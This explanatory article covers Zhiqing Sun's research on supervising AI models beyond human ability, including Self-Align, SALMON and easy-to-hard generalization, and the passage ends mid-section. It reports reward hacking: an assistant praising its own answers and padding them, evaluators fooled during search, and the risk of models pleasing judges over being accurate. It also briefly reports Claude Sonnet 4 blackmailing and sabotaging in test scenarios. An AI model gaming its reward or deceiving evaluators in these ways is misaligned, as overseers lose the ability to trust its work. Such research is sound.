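# Zhiqing Sun's work on supervising AI models beyond human ability

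## The problem of supervising stronger models, and Zhiqing Sun's part in it

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that their human supervisors cannot reliably do or judge. The term also covers methods meant to solve it. The problem arises because developers train language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, largely on what people write for them and what people approve of. Zhiqing Sun, a computer scientist who studied at Carnegie Mellon University and then worked at OpenAI and Meta, was first author of several papers in 2023 and 2024 on training models with much less of that supervision. The early papers replaced most human labels with a short list of written principles. A later one used human labels only for easy problems and tested how far the training carried over to hard ones. Sun did not initially present this work as an answer to scalable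 oversight, but he later did.

### How people train a language model

A language model begins as a base model, a network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Given a question, a base model may answer it or continue with more questions, since text on the internet does both. Developers usually turn the base model into an assistant in two steps.

The first is supervised fine-tuning. People write demonstrations (prompts paired with good responses), and developers continue training the model on them until it gives high probability to similar responses. The model learns to imitate the demonstrations, including their mistakes.

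The second step is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, in which people compare responses instead of writing them. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *SALMON*, describe it as two stages. In the first, annotators look at two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A separate model, the reward model, then learns to give every response a score, with the preferred response of each pair scoring higher. The usual training loss, which goes back to the statisticians Bradley and Terry, is

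$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbf{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{preferred}}) - r(x, y_{\text{other}})\big)\right]$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* a response, *r* the score, and σ a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, which serves as a predicted probability. If one response scores two points above the other, the reward model in effect predicts that a person will prefer it 88 percent of the time. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change the loss.

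In the second stage the assistant writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant so as to raise

$$\mathbf{E}\left[\,r(x,y) - \beta \cdot \mathbb{D}_{KL}\big(\pi^{\text{RL}}(y|x)\,\|\,\pi^{\text{INIT}}(y|x)\big)\right]$$

The first term is the score. The second measures how far the assistant's probabilities have drifted from those it had when the stage began, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. Developers add this penalty because the reward model only approximates what people want. An assistant that trains long enough against a fixed scorer tends to find responses that score well without being any better, which is known as reward hacking. Sun and his co-authors saw this when their assistant began praising its own answers.

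The standard remedy is to have annotators compare the assistant's newest responses and update the reward model with the results. This takes a lot of labour. Sun and colleagues note that one earlier project needed to update both the reward model and the assistant every week, and that the developers of Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat collected new preferences weekly over five rounds. Sun and colleagues count 27,540 human demonstrations and 1,418,091 human comparisons used for LLaMA-2-Chat. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, used 12,725 demonstrations and 33,207 comparisons.

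### When the judges cannot judge

Both steps assume that a competent person is providing the demonstrations or judgments. Fine-tuning fails first, because nobody can write out a solution that nobody can find. RLHF works for longer because recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one, so annotators can still pick the better of two responses even when the model writes better than any of them. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) give a common description of the problem, that methods built on human demonstrations or judgments leave a system's learned abilities "upper-bounded by human capabilities". That is roughly right for fine-tuning. RLHF is also limited, but by what people can judge, which may be a good deal more than what they can do.

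OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, the announcement of a funding programme for research on superhuman systems, gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People could not reliably tell whether the code was safe to run. The problem is that they would still give an answer if asked which of two such programs they preferred.

Suppose that annotators repeatedly compare a correct solution with a wrong one. If they choose the correct one 60 percent of the time, the loss above is lowest when the correct solution scores about 0.4 points higher. The annotators are poor judges, but with enough comparisons their random errors average out and the reward model still ranks the correct solution first. Now suppose the wrong solution is more fluent and confident, so that they choose the correct one only 40 percent of the time. The loss is then lowest when the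 wrong solution scores about 0.4 points higher. Reinforcement learning will push the assistant towards fluent, confident error, and more labels will only reinforce the wrong ranking. Because the loss has no term for truth, the reward model learns about correctness only through people's preferences, and the assistant is trained to exploit systematic weaknesses in their judgment.

In 2023, Sun and colleagues warned of a "looming danger" that future models "may value appeasing human evaluators over ensuring accuracy". They cited 2022 work by Jacob Andreas and by Ethan Perez and colleagues for the idea. They thought humans could still judge the models of the time.

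This problem differs from that of the self-praising assistant, although in both cases the score goes up and the work does not improve. Annotators can recognize self-praise and mark it down, so a new round of labels helps. But if they cannot follow the million lines of code, they cannot tell what to mark down, and adding annotators of the same ability or giving the current ones more hours would not change that.

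### Scalable oversight and sandwiching

The term "scalable oversight" predates the AI assistants it now mostly concerns. Dario Amodei and colleagues used it in 2016, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, for the problem of training a system properly when checking its behaviour is too expensive to do often. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, gave it the meaning that Sun's papers rely on, the supervision of systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Unlimited money would solve the first problem, because competent judges exist and only their time is short, but money alone does not solve the second, because people may lack the skills to judge the system's work.

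Some people also use the term "scalable oversight" more broadly than others. OpenAI lists it as one research direction among several and describes it as using AI systems to help people evaluate the outputs of other AI systems. It lists weak-to-strong generalization separately, in which a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's flawed labels and does better than that supervisor. Sun and colleagues place their 2024 work under the challenge of scalable oversight, but they distinguish it from research that helps people judge a model's outputs. They aim for a model that does well on hard tasks where human supervision may be missing. This clearly counts as scalable oversight under the broad definition, but under OpenAI's narrower one it is only related work, because it doesn't make people better at checking answers to the hard tasks.

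Methods of overseeing stronger models are hard to test, because if nobody can judge the answers, nobody can say whether the method worked. The usual solution is an experimental design called sandwiching, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The experimenter picks a task on which the model knows more than ordinary people but less than experts. The non-experts try to get good answers with help from AI but not from the experts, who check the results at the end. If the results come close to expert quality, the method has let people supervise a system that knew more than they did. Bowman and colleagues ran a simple version in which people answered questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. These people did better than the assistant alone, and better than they did without it.

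Sun and colleagues say that their framework fits the sandwiching idea, and it broadly does. They train with human supervision on the easier problems of a mathematics benchmark and test on the harder ones. The benchmark's answers to the hard problems take the place of the experts, and are kept out of training and used for the final score. The fit is imperfect because the design has no non-experts working with an AI system, only labels that stop at a certain difficulty.

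Both designs use problems that someone can already answer, so their conclusions may not hold for problems that no one can. The participants in a sandwiching experiment lack knowledge that other people have. The experiment cannot test whether a method that makes up for that gap would also work once the model has surpassed the experts. The future examples that Sun and his co-authors give are of this second kind. They mention the Millennium Prize Problems, famous questions in mathematics that were nearly all unsolved when the paper appeared.

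### Who Zhiqing Sun is

The two 2023 papers list Sun at Carnegie Mellon's Language Technologies Institute. According to a note in the second, he did the work during an internship at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab. In the 2024 paper, he thanks Google for a doctoral fellowship.

That paper also acknowledges support from OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants. OpenAI set up the $10 million programme with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, to give grants of $100,000 to $2 million to academic laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers. *Research Highlight*, a notice from the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago about another recipient, says that 50 of 2,700 applicants received money. Sun and his co-authors do not say which of them held the grant or how large it was.

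The evidence for the rest of his career is thinner. It comes from *Zhiqing Sun*, an entry in the third-party online encyclopedia IQ.wiki. According to that entry, Sun defended a thesis called "Scalable Alignment of Large Language Models Towards Truth-Seeking, Complex Reasoning, and Human Values" on February 28, and a timeline on the site gives the year as 2025. The thesis reportedly combines his work on self-alignment, on reward models that follow written instructions and on generalization from easy to hard problems with two other methods, Fact-RLHF for factual accuracy and Lean-STaR for reasoning.

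The same timeline has him joining OpenAI in June 2024, about eight months before his defence, and Meta in July 2025. It gives every date as the first of a month, so these dates are accurate to the month at best. According to IQ.wiki, his work at OpenAI contributed to the o3 model; the "deep research" agent, which gathers and combines information over many steps; ChatGPT agent, which operates a browser for the user; and BrowseComp, a benchmark of how well such agents find obscure facts online. The entry lists his current post as researcher at Meta Superintelligence Labs.

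### From cheaper labels to stronger models

Sun's three main papers on supervision appeared within a year of one another. Sun, Yikang Shen, Yiming Yang and Chuang Gan co-wrote all three, but the reasons they give for the work differ considerably between papers.

In *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (May 2023), Sun, Shen and colleagues give practical reasons for relying less on human supervision. They object to "the high cost of obtaining human supervision" and call the supervision itself unreliable, inconsistent and prone to bias. They present Self-Align as a method that needs fewer than 300 lines of human annotation, compared with at least 50,000 for InstructGPT and a comparable open model. The abstract and introduction don't discuss models that people cannot judge. More money and better annotators would reduce the problems they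 do describe.

By October, Sun and colleagues still put the complaint about cost first, but they added a second complaint that fine-tuning and RLHF assume people can always demonstrate or evaluate what an advanced system does. Citing Amodei and Bowman, they wrote, "We aim to develop a new methodology that facilitates scalable oversight." The experiments arguably lagged behind this aim. The paper's main comparison with other assistants uses MT-Bench, a test of general conversational ability, where people have little difficulty telling good answers from bad. The comparison measures how few human labels the method needs, but not whether the method would work on tasks beyond human judgment.

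The March 2024 paper is mainly about the second complaint. Sun and colleagues ask how to "keep improving the systems when their capabilities have surpassed the levels of humans", and this time they build the experiment around the question by providing human supervision for some problems and not for others. They no longer object to the cost of human labels or, more surprisingly, to their quality. They assume in a footnote that human supervision on easy tasks is generally of high quality, and they use a dataset in which people had marked the individual steps of mathematical solutions as right or wrong. In May 2023 the aim had been to get away from human labels. Ten months later the method depended on them, provided that the problems were easy enough. The two positions can be reconciled, since checking a step of school algebra is a much more definite job than saying which of two chat responses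 is more helpful. But they are different diagnoses of what is wrong with human supervision, and they call for different remedies.

Sun and his co-authors had named scalable oversight as their aim two months before OpenAI announced the grants in December 2023, so OpenAI's money does not seem to explain the start of the change. OpenAI's influence on the 2024 paper is easier to see. One of the paper's diagrams explains "scalable alignment" as "superalignment", OpenAI's own word for the problem, and sets the paper's approach beside the weak-to-strong experiments that OpenAI had just published. The title of the thesis also uses "scalable alignment".

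In the remarks IQ.wiki reports from his time at OpenAI, Sun discusses agents and how to measure them. For example, he compared BrowseComp to programming and mathematics competitions. Apart from his thesis, he appears to have said nothing in public about scalable oversight since 2024.

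## 2023: replacing human labels with written principles

Sun's first two papers on supervision build on a method from the AI company Anthropic. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train an assistant to decline harmful requests and explain why. Instead of asking people which answers were harmful, they wrote a short list of principles, which they called a constitution, and had a language model apply it.

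### Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues start with a model that already follows instructions and give it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, such as a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. Following two fixed instructions, the model criticises its own answer under one of 16 principles, then rewrites the answer accordingly. After four rounds for each prompt, they fine-tune a base model on the rewritten answers. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewritten answers were generally less harmful. For large models, skipping the criticism made no noticeable difference.

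The next stage follows RLHF but replaces the human annotators with a model, so it is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to a prompt. A feedback model receives both answers and a randomly drawn principle as a multiple-choice question, and the probabilities it assigns to (A) and (B) become the label. A reward model is trained on these labels, and the rest of the process is the same as in RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes this as replacing $\mathbb{P}_{\text{human}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$, the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other, with $\mathbb{P}_{\text{AI}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$. The method therefore depends on how well the AI's preferences match people's, and on how the AI's biases affect the model being trained.

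Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method, because the evaluators were told to mark down evasive answers, while the earlier human labellers had probably rewarded them.

Bai and colleagues still relied a good deal on human labels. They trained the instruction-following model with RLHF, and the reward model on 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness and 182,831 AI comparisons of harmlessness. They expected that a base model with enough prompting could become helpful without human feedback, but left that to future work.

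### Self-Align and Dromedary

Five months later, Sun and his co-authors published Self-Align, which starts from a base model, Meta's LLaMA-65b. The model first writes its own training questions, imitating 175 seed prompts from an earlier project. Sun and his co-authors added 20 prompts for types of question that a model with fixed knowledge cannot answer or is likely to get wrong, such as questions that need legal expertise or real-time information.

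The base model then answers the questions using a prompt that contains 16 principles and five worked examples. In one example, a user asks who is president of the United States in 2025. The researchers wrote a passage of "internal thoughts" by hand and placed it before the assistant's answer. In this passage, the assistant notes that the question concerns 2025 while its knowledge ends in 2021, and picks out the principles on helpfulness, candor and dated knowledge. It then replies that it cannot predict who will be president and suggests checking a current source. Given a new question, the base model follows the same pattern, choosing the relevant principles and applying them in its answer.

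In the third stage, principle engraving, Sun and colleagues deleted the principles, examples and thoughts and fine-tuned the base model on only the questions and answers. The model learned to give the same kind of answers without the prompt, which was more than 1,700 tokens (pieces of words) long. It did better on alignment benchmarks than the prompted model that had written its training answers. But its answers were often too short, and it sometimes recited Wikipedia without addressing the question. In the last stage, verbose cloning, they therefore prompted this model to write at length and trained the base model on the longer answers.

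The human input was 195 seed prompts, 16 principles and five examples. The resulting assistant, Dromedary, gave truthful answers to 72 percent of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The base model scored 57 percent, and Text-Davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, scored 60 percent. Dromedary also beat GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, on a multiple-choice version of the test, though with a modified way of ranking the options.

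Dromedary was less truthful than Vicuna, an open model trained on people's conversations with ChatGPT, which gave truthful answers 84 percent of the time. On a test of choosing the more helpful, honest or harmless answer, Dromedary scored 83 percent, compared with 87 for ChatGPT and 77 for the base model. When GPT-4 judged answers to open-ended questions, Dromedary beat Text-Davinci-003 but lost to both ChatGPT and Vicuna. ChatGPT was trained with extensive human feedback, and Vicuna benefited from that feedback indirectly by learning from ChatGPT. Written principles closed much of the gap between a base model and a good assistant, but human labels still seemed to help.

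### SALMON's reward model

SALMON, from October 2023, was meant to close that gap. Sun and colleagues asked whether RLAIF could replace RLHF entirely, for general ability as well as safety, and reported "a definitive confirmation". They began with a LLaMA-2-70b model trained with an improved version of Self-Align.

This model writes two answers to each of about 9,800 prompts and compares them itself, once under each of ten principles. The score for a principle is the gap between the log probabilities the model gives to "(A)" and "(B)" as the better answer. Models tend to favour an answer because of its position, so the researchers also score each pair in the reverse order and average the two results.

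To make a training example, they draw a few of the principles at random and turn some into their opposites. The opposite of "Concise", for instance, tells the assistant to avoid addressing the task directly. The principle with the largest gap between the two answers then decides which one counts as better. The paper's own example uses three principles and gives each answer a separate score:

| Principle | Answer A | Answer B | Result |
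|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 2 | 1 | A leads by 1 |
| Ethical, negated | 3 | 5 | A leads by 2, since the lower score now wins |
| Specific | 6 | 5 | A leads by 1 |

The negated principle has the largest gap, so A gets the label. If "Ethical" had kept its normal meaning, the same rule would have picked B on that principle alone, even though A leads on the other two and each answer's scores add up to 11.

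The reward model takes the prompt, the answer and these principles as input, and learns to score A above B because the principles call for the less ethical answer. Sun and colleagues found that such examples helped the model interpret prohibitions, an ability they needed later. During reinforcement learning, they give the reward model three principles for each prompt, drawn from a new list of 14, so they can change what the assistant is trained to do by editing the principles.

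### Reward hacking in SALMON

In early runs, the assistant raised its score in three ways. It gave general advice instead of a concrete solution, praised its own answers, and taught too much, for example by adding similar problems after solving the one it was given. Sun and colleagues kept the same reward model and wrote one extra principle against each habit, rather than collecting new human comparisons.

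The researchers tested the remedy for self-praise on a set of comparisons. With ordinary principles about helpfulness, the reward model agreed with human annotators on 72.1 percent of them. The researchers then added a sentence praising the response as helpful, accurate and safe, apparently to the answer that people had rejected, and agreement fell to 17.3 percent. With principles such as one against an AI commenting on its own response, agreement rose to 89.8 percent, higher than on the original comparisons, presumably because the praise now identified the worse answer. The reward model had followed the new rule but had not become better at judging helpfulness, as its agreement on the unaltered comparisons was slightly lower than before, at 69.8 percent.

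Bai and colleagues had encountered a similar problem. With too much training, their assistant became harsh, or told people that they were "valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most hostile prompts. Rewriting the principles seemed to help there too. But their reward model does not take the principles as input, so changing the wording requires generating new AI labels and training a new reward model.

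### Dromedary-2 and its human data

The finished assistant, Dromedary-2, scored 7.4 on MT-Bench, which GPT-4 grades, against 6.9 for LLaMA-2-Chat. Self-Align had brought it level with LLaMA-2-Chat before any reinforcement learning, so the lead came from SALMON. LLaMA-2-Chat did better on AlpacaEval, also graded by GPT-4, where it beat Text-Davinci-003's answers 92.7 percent of the time, compared with 88.3 percent for Dromedary-2.

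LLaMA-2-Chat was trained on more than a million human comparisons. For their own model, Sun and colleagues list six demonstrations, 31 principles and no comparisons. The zero is misleading because, before training the reward model on any synthetic labels, they trained it on 160,000 human preferences that Anthropic had released. They also used another 160,000 from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset they describe as synthetic despite its name. Collecting no new comparisons still saved a lot of work, but the method relied on existing human judgments.

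A bonus for longer answers also contributed to the score. Sun and colleagues added it because their judge "occasionally struggles to discern the more helpful response", and because they had observed that users and well-trained assistants tend to prefer longer answers. GPT-4 may share that preference, so part of the gain on MT-Bench could come from length. They left human evaluation to future work.

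### Differences from Constitutional AI

| | Constitutional AI | Self-Align | SALMON |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the model applies principles | After answering, to revise, and when comparing answers | Before answering | When comparing answers, and each time the reward model scores one |
| RLHF needed first | Yes, for helpfulness | No | No |
| What the reward model reads | Prompt and answer | There is no reward model | Prompt, answer and principles |

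Self-Align must fit all its principles into one prompt, while Constitutional AI draws them one at a time and can use a longer list. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that Anthropic's Claude was using at least 58 rules in 2023. SALMON draws only a few principles at a time, but it picks them at random, so it may score an answer on principles that have little to do with the question.

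### AI feedback and written principles since 2023

Bai and colleagues had not compared human and AI labels under otherwise equal conditions. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google did so in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. Human evaluators preferred the RLAIF model's summaries to those of the starting model 71 percent of the time, and the RLHF model's 73 percent of the time. For helpful dialogue the figures were 63 and 64 percent, and neither difference was statistically significant. Evaluators rated 88 percent of the RLAIF model's responses harmless, compared with 76 percent of the RLHF model's.

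The labelling model in those experiments was much larger than the model being trained. Lee and colleagues also tried a same-size labeller for summaries, and evaluators still preferred the result to the starting model 68 percent of the time. In another test, on helpfulness, they used the same model as the starting point and the scorer, and evaluators preferred the trained version 66 percent of the time. So a model can improve using its own judgments, at least on tasks where people can confirm the improvement.

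Written principles have since become a regular part of training at the largest companies. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that Claude uses its constitution to write training conversations and to rank possible responses. The company has also replaced its list of standalone principles with a document that explains the reasons for them, because it thinks explanations generalize better to new situations.

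*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a technique close to principle engraving. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. It misbehaved 22 percent of the time, and training it on examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios reduced this only to 15 percent. The researchers then generated new examples with instructions added to the prompt, and removed the instructions before training. The new examples contained more reasoning about ethics, and with the best instructions the rate fell to about 3 percent.

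OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company trains and tests its models against the document but writes it mainly for people. It uses more than one method to teach the document to models, including deliberative alignment, in which a model learns to reason about written safety rules before it answers. OpenAI considers this and similar techniques useful but "not a complete solution", because a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons.

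### Tasks that people cannot judge

Bai and colleagues wrote in 2022 that for AI to supervise powerful AI, the supervisor would have to grow more capable along with the system it supervises and remain aligned with human goals. SALMON does not obviously meet the first requirement, because the judge and the generator begin as the same model, and the reward model then stays fixed while the generator trains against it.

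If the model has learned a false medical claim, it will tend to repeat the claim in its answers and, as judge, to favour answers that contain it. A principle that requires accuracy does not help, because the model lacks the knowledge to apply it. Swapping the order of the answers cancels a bias towards the first position, but it does not correct this error, which favours the same answer in both orders. Collecting more labels from the same judge would only repeat the error.

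Kutasov and colleagues seem to have found a case of this. They tried choosing training examples with a preference model, Anthropic's term for a reward model, that was "similar to Claude itself". This worked even worse than their first filter, a language model prompted to reject examples of misbehaviour. They think the preference model was poor at identifying appropriate behaviour in those scenarios. They could notice this because people can easily recognise blackmail.

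The three hacks in SALMON were just as easy to recognise. Sun and colleagues found them by reading the assistant's outputs, and a reader can spot self-praise or vague advice without knowing the right answer. A reader would not spot a subtle error in a long proof this way, and people can't write a principle against a fault they haven't noticed. Sun and colleagues suggest in a footnote that language models could describe such patterns instead of people. That might well save more labour, but a model with the same weaknesses as the generator would probably miss the errors that matter most here.

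However, the training as a whole seems to have made Dromedary-2 right more often on some tasks, and not merely more agreeable. It solved 40.6 percent of a set of programming problems, against 31.5 percent for the base model. On a set of reasoning tasks, it scored 66.3 percent against the base model's 57.7 when the models reasoned step by step, but 51.4 against 53.1 when they answered directly. These scores do not separate SALMON's effect from Self-Align's. One hand-picked sample concerns a number that leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 10, and asks what remainder twice that number leaves when divided by 4. Before SALMON the model answered 8, which is impossible, and afterwards it correctly answered 0. But these problems all have known answers, and the gains may come from abilities the base model already had. Neither paper tests whether a model's own judgments can be trusted where people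 have no answer to check them against.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that Dromedary-2 still invented facts and made reasoning mistakes, and they suspect that the reward model's limits are a cause. They add that principles are hard to write for unforeseen situations, that principles can conflict, and that the best ones vary with the task. They propose involving ethicists and other outsiders in writing the principles, and choosing principles to suit each question. To reduce factual errors, they suggest connecting the reward model to fact-checking tools and letting the assistant look things up, which would give both information that the principles don't contain.

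## December 2023 to 2024: weak-to-strong and easy-to-hard generalization

Self-Align and SALMON left open whether a model can learn a task that its supervisor judges badly. In December 2023, a team at OpenAI found an easier way to study this than asking people to supervise a model that knew more than they did. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) had a small language model supervise a large one. Three months later, Sun and colleagues instead tried supervision that is correct but covers only easy problems.

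### A small model as supervisor

Burns and colleagues first fine-tune a small model on half of a dataset, using the correct answers. The small model then labels the other half, with the mistakes one would expect of it, and they fine-tune a large model on those labels. For comparison they also fine-tune the large model on correct answers, and take its score as the most it can do. Their measure, performance gap recovered (PGR), is

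$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

A student that does no better than its supervisor scores 0, and one that does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers scores 1.

One of their smaller experiments used images. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labels 56.6 percent of the test images correctly. A much better vision model reaches 74.9 percent when it learns from correct labels and 64.2 percent when it learns from AlexNet's, so it recovers 7.6 of the 18.3 points between AlexNet's score and its own best, or 42 percent of the gap. A less capable model reaches only 60.7 percent with AlexNet's labels but recovers more of its gap, 58 percent, because it reaches only 63.7 percent with correct labels.

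Burns and colleagues suggest that a student can outperform its supervisor because the student, a large model, has already learned most of what the task requires from its pretraining text. The labels only have to indicate which task is wanted, and flawed labels can do that. How much the student improves on its labels depends on the kind of flaw. It could average out random mistakes and do much better than its labels, but it gained very little when the researchers built a supervisor whose mistakes it could reproduce exactly.

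### Results on language, chess and human preferences

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest trained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. On 22 language datasets, which the researchers turned into yes-or-no questions about ethics, common sense, sentiment and so on, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the figure was about 25 percent. A change to the training loss raised it to nearly 80:

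$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), \hat{f}_t(x)\big)$$

CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as a prediction moves away from its target. The student's prediction is $f(x)$, the supervisor's label is $f_w(x)$, and $\hat{f}_t(x)$ is the student's own prediction rounded to yes or no. For the largest students, α rises to 0.75, and the second term, which rewards the student for being confident, then has three times the weight of the first, which rewards agreement with the supervisor. The rounding threshold is set so that exactly half of each batch rounds to yes. This suits these datasets because the researchers had balanced them, but it is hard to apply to tasks such as writing an essay or a program.

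In chess, the models had to find the best next move in a puzzle. Students trained by the smallest supervisors recovered almost none of the performance gap, but the share recovered could exceed 40 percent when supervisor and student were close in size. Training in stages, with each model labelling puzzles for the next larger one, improved the results.

The third task was closest to RLHF. A small reward model, trained on the human comparisons used to train ChatGPT, labelled further comparisons for a larger reward model. The larger one recovered about 10 percent of the gap, and rarely more than 20 percent. Training it first to predict the text of the responses, without the preferences, added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models. They did not train an assistant against any of these reward models, so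 they did not measure how much reward hacking would follow.

They call their methods proofs of concept and give two reasons the experiment may be too easy. First, the models' training text probably covers many of these tasks, at least indirectly, whereas nobody has written down superhuman knowledge. The image experiment partly addresses this concern, because its student models saw no labels in pretraining.

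The second concerns imitation, and seems to me the more serious for anyone hoping to rely on the method. Large models were poor at copying small models' mistakes, but a future model trained on human writing may be very good at predicting human mistakes. To test this, the researchers put the supervisor's answer into the prompt, which made copying trivial. Average recovery fell from around 20 percent to almost zero, and from around 80 percent to about 5 percent with the modified loss.

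### Wrong labels or missing labels

People supervising a stronger model would probably judge easy tasks correctly and make more mistakes on harder ones, and they would not always know which judgments were wrong. Burns and colleagues train the student on labels that include such mistakes and test whether it can avoid repeating them. Sun and colleagues instead train on correct labels for easier problems and test how well the model handles harder ones. This keeps the model from learning its supervisor's mistakes, but someone must first sort the problems by difficulty. A mathematics benchmark comes with difficulty ratings, whereas people reviewing a million lines of code would have to work out for themselves which parts they could judge reliably.

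Burns and colleagues tried a rough form of this sorting, keeping only the 5 to 20 percent of examples on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the labels were about 60 percent accurate and stopped helping once accuracy reached around 70 to 80 percent.

They also tested training on easy examples with correct labels. Chess puzzles have ratings based on how well people do on them, so the researchers fine-tuned models on puzzles rated below cutoffs ranging from 800 to 1300. The models often improved on puzzles rated up to 1500 or higher, but did about the same as before or slightly worse on puzzles rated above 2000. The researchers said it was unclear which of the two setups was more relevant and that easy-to-hard generalization needed more thorough study.

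Those chess models had to find the move themselves. The main idea Sun and colleagues added was to train a second model to judge solutions to the easy problems, then use it on the hard ones.

### Three kinds of evaluator

They use the MATH benchmark, which has 12,500 competition problems in five levels of difficulty. They count levels 1 to 3 as easy and train on the questions, worked solutions and answers. For levels 4 and 5, which they count as hard, training may use only the questions. The test set, MATH500, has 500 problems, and the reported percentages fit a split of 238 easy and 262 hard.

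The generator is Llemma, an open model trained further on mathematical text, with 7 or 34 billion parameters ("7b" and "34b"). Sun and colleagues fine-tune it on worked solutions to the easy problems. The evaluator starts from the same base model and learns to give scores, in one of three ways:

- An outcome reward model learns whether the whole solution reaches the correct answer.
- A process reward model learns whether each step is correct.
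- A combined model, which they call an outcome and process reward model, trains on both kinds of label.

In a test of the 7B evaluators, the process model correctly classified 80.4 percent of steps and 63.5 percent of whole solutions, while the outcome model correctly classified 64.3 percent of steps and 71.7 percent of solutions. The combined model nearly matched the process model on steps, at 79.8 percent, and was the best on solutions, at 74.4 percent. It was also the most useful for picking solutions when the step labels came from people. With automatically generated step labels, adding outcome labels made little difference, perhaps because the automatic labels already derive from final answers.

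The outcome model's scores agreed more with the process model's scores than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. Sun and colleagues take this to mean that the outcome model had learned to recognize correct steps, which is simpler than working out the answer. This would help explain why an evaluator trained on easy problems is useful on hard ones, since a hard problem may need more steps, but many of them are still ordinary algebra.

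### Choosing among many solutions

The simplest use of an evaluator is re-ranking, in which the generator writes many solutions and the evaluator helps to choose one. Best-of-*n* takes the solution with the highest score, where a solution's score is that of its weakest step. Majority voting needs no evaluator and takes the most common final answer. Weighted voting combines the two ideas, adding up the scores of all the solutions that reach the same answer:

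$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i\,:\,a_i = a} r_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the answer of solution *i*, and $r_i$ is the product of the solution's step scores, so a single bad step lowers the whole score.

One level 4 problem asks how many sides a regular polygon has if each interior angle is 6.5 times each exterior angle. The interior angles of a polygon with *n* sides add up to 180(*n* − 2) degrees and the exterior angles to 360, so 180(*n* − 2) = 6.5 × 360, which gives *n* = 15. Many of the generator's solutions were wrong. In the one that Sun and colleagues print, the generator sets 6.5(*n* − 2) equal to 180(*n* − 2), gets 6.5 = 180, concludes that no such polygon exists and answers 0.

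| Answer | Votes | Total score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 132 | 0.03 | 0.0002 |
| 15 | 94 | 17.3 | 0.18 |

Majority voting picks 0 and weighted voting picks 15. The evaluator's scores separated the right and wrong answers less clearly in the other example in the paper, a level 5 problem about a robot's speed. The 139 votes for the wrong answer had a total score of 11.3, and the 99 votes for the correct one had a total of 23.7.

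With 1,024 solutions per problem and a combined evaluator, the 34b generator reached 52.5 percent on MATH500. Converted from percentages to problems and rounded, the results are:

| Method (34b generator and evaluator) | Easy, of 238 | Hard, of 262 |
|---|---|---|
| One solution | 89 | 27 |
| Majority voting | 163 | 69 |
| Best-of-*n* | 161 | 71 |
| Weighted voting | 177 | 85 |

Most of the improvement over a single solution comes from voting without an evaluator. Adding the evaluator solves about 16 more hard problems and 14 more easy ones. Sun and colleagues conclude from results like these that evaluators generalize from easy to hard better than generators do. Best-of-*n* does no better overall than majority voting. They suspect reward hacking, meaning that a search through a thousand solutions will turn up some that the evaluator wrongly scores highly. One such solution matters less in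 weighted voting, because it has to outweigh every solution that reaches a different answer.

A small evaluator also helped a larger generator. With the 7b evaluator, the 34b generator solved 50.7 percent of all problems, compared with 46.5 percent with majority voting. This is fairly close to the situation Burns and colleagues had in mind, although here the weaker model had learned from correct labels.

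Sun and colleagues repeated the re-ranking experiment on APPS, a set of programming problems, using an outcome evaluator and training only on the introductory problems. A 34b generator's single best guess solved 6 percent of the interview-level problems and 1 percent of the competition problems. Having the evaluator choose among 16 programs raised these figures to 10.7 and 3 percent. The percentages fit a test with 100 competition problems, so the gain at that level is from one problem to three. Across all levels, the evaluator chose a correct program for 13 percent of problems, while at least one of the 16 programs was correct for 21.4 percent.

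### Training against the evaluator

In the last set of experiments, Sun and colleagues used the process reward model to train the 7b generator by reinforcement learning, rather than to re-rank its solutions. The trained generator then answered each question once. The training data came from two sets, PRM800K, which contains GPT-4 solutions with steps labeled by humans, and MetaMath, which contains ChatGPT solutions with steps labeled automatically. The table gives the number of test problems solved, again converted from percentages. PPO is the algorithm commonly used in RLHF, and iterative DPO learns from pairs of better and worse solutions.

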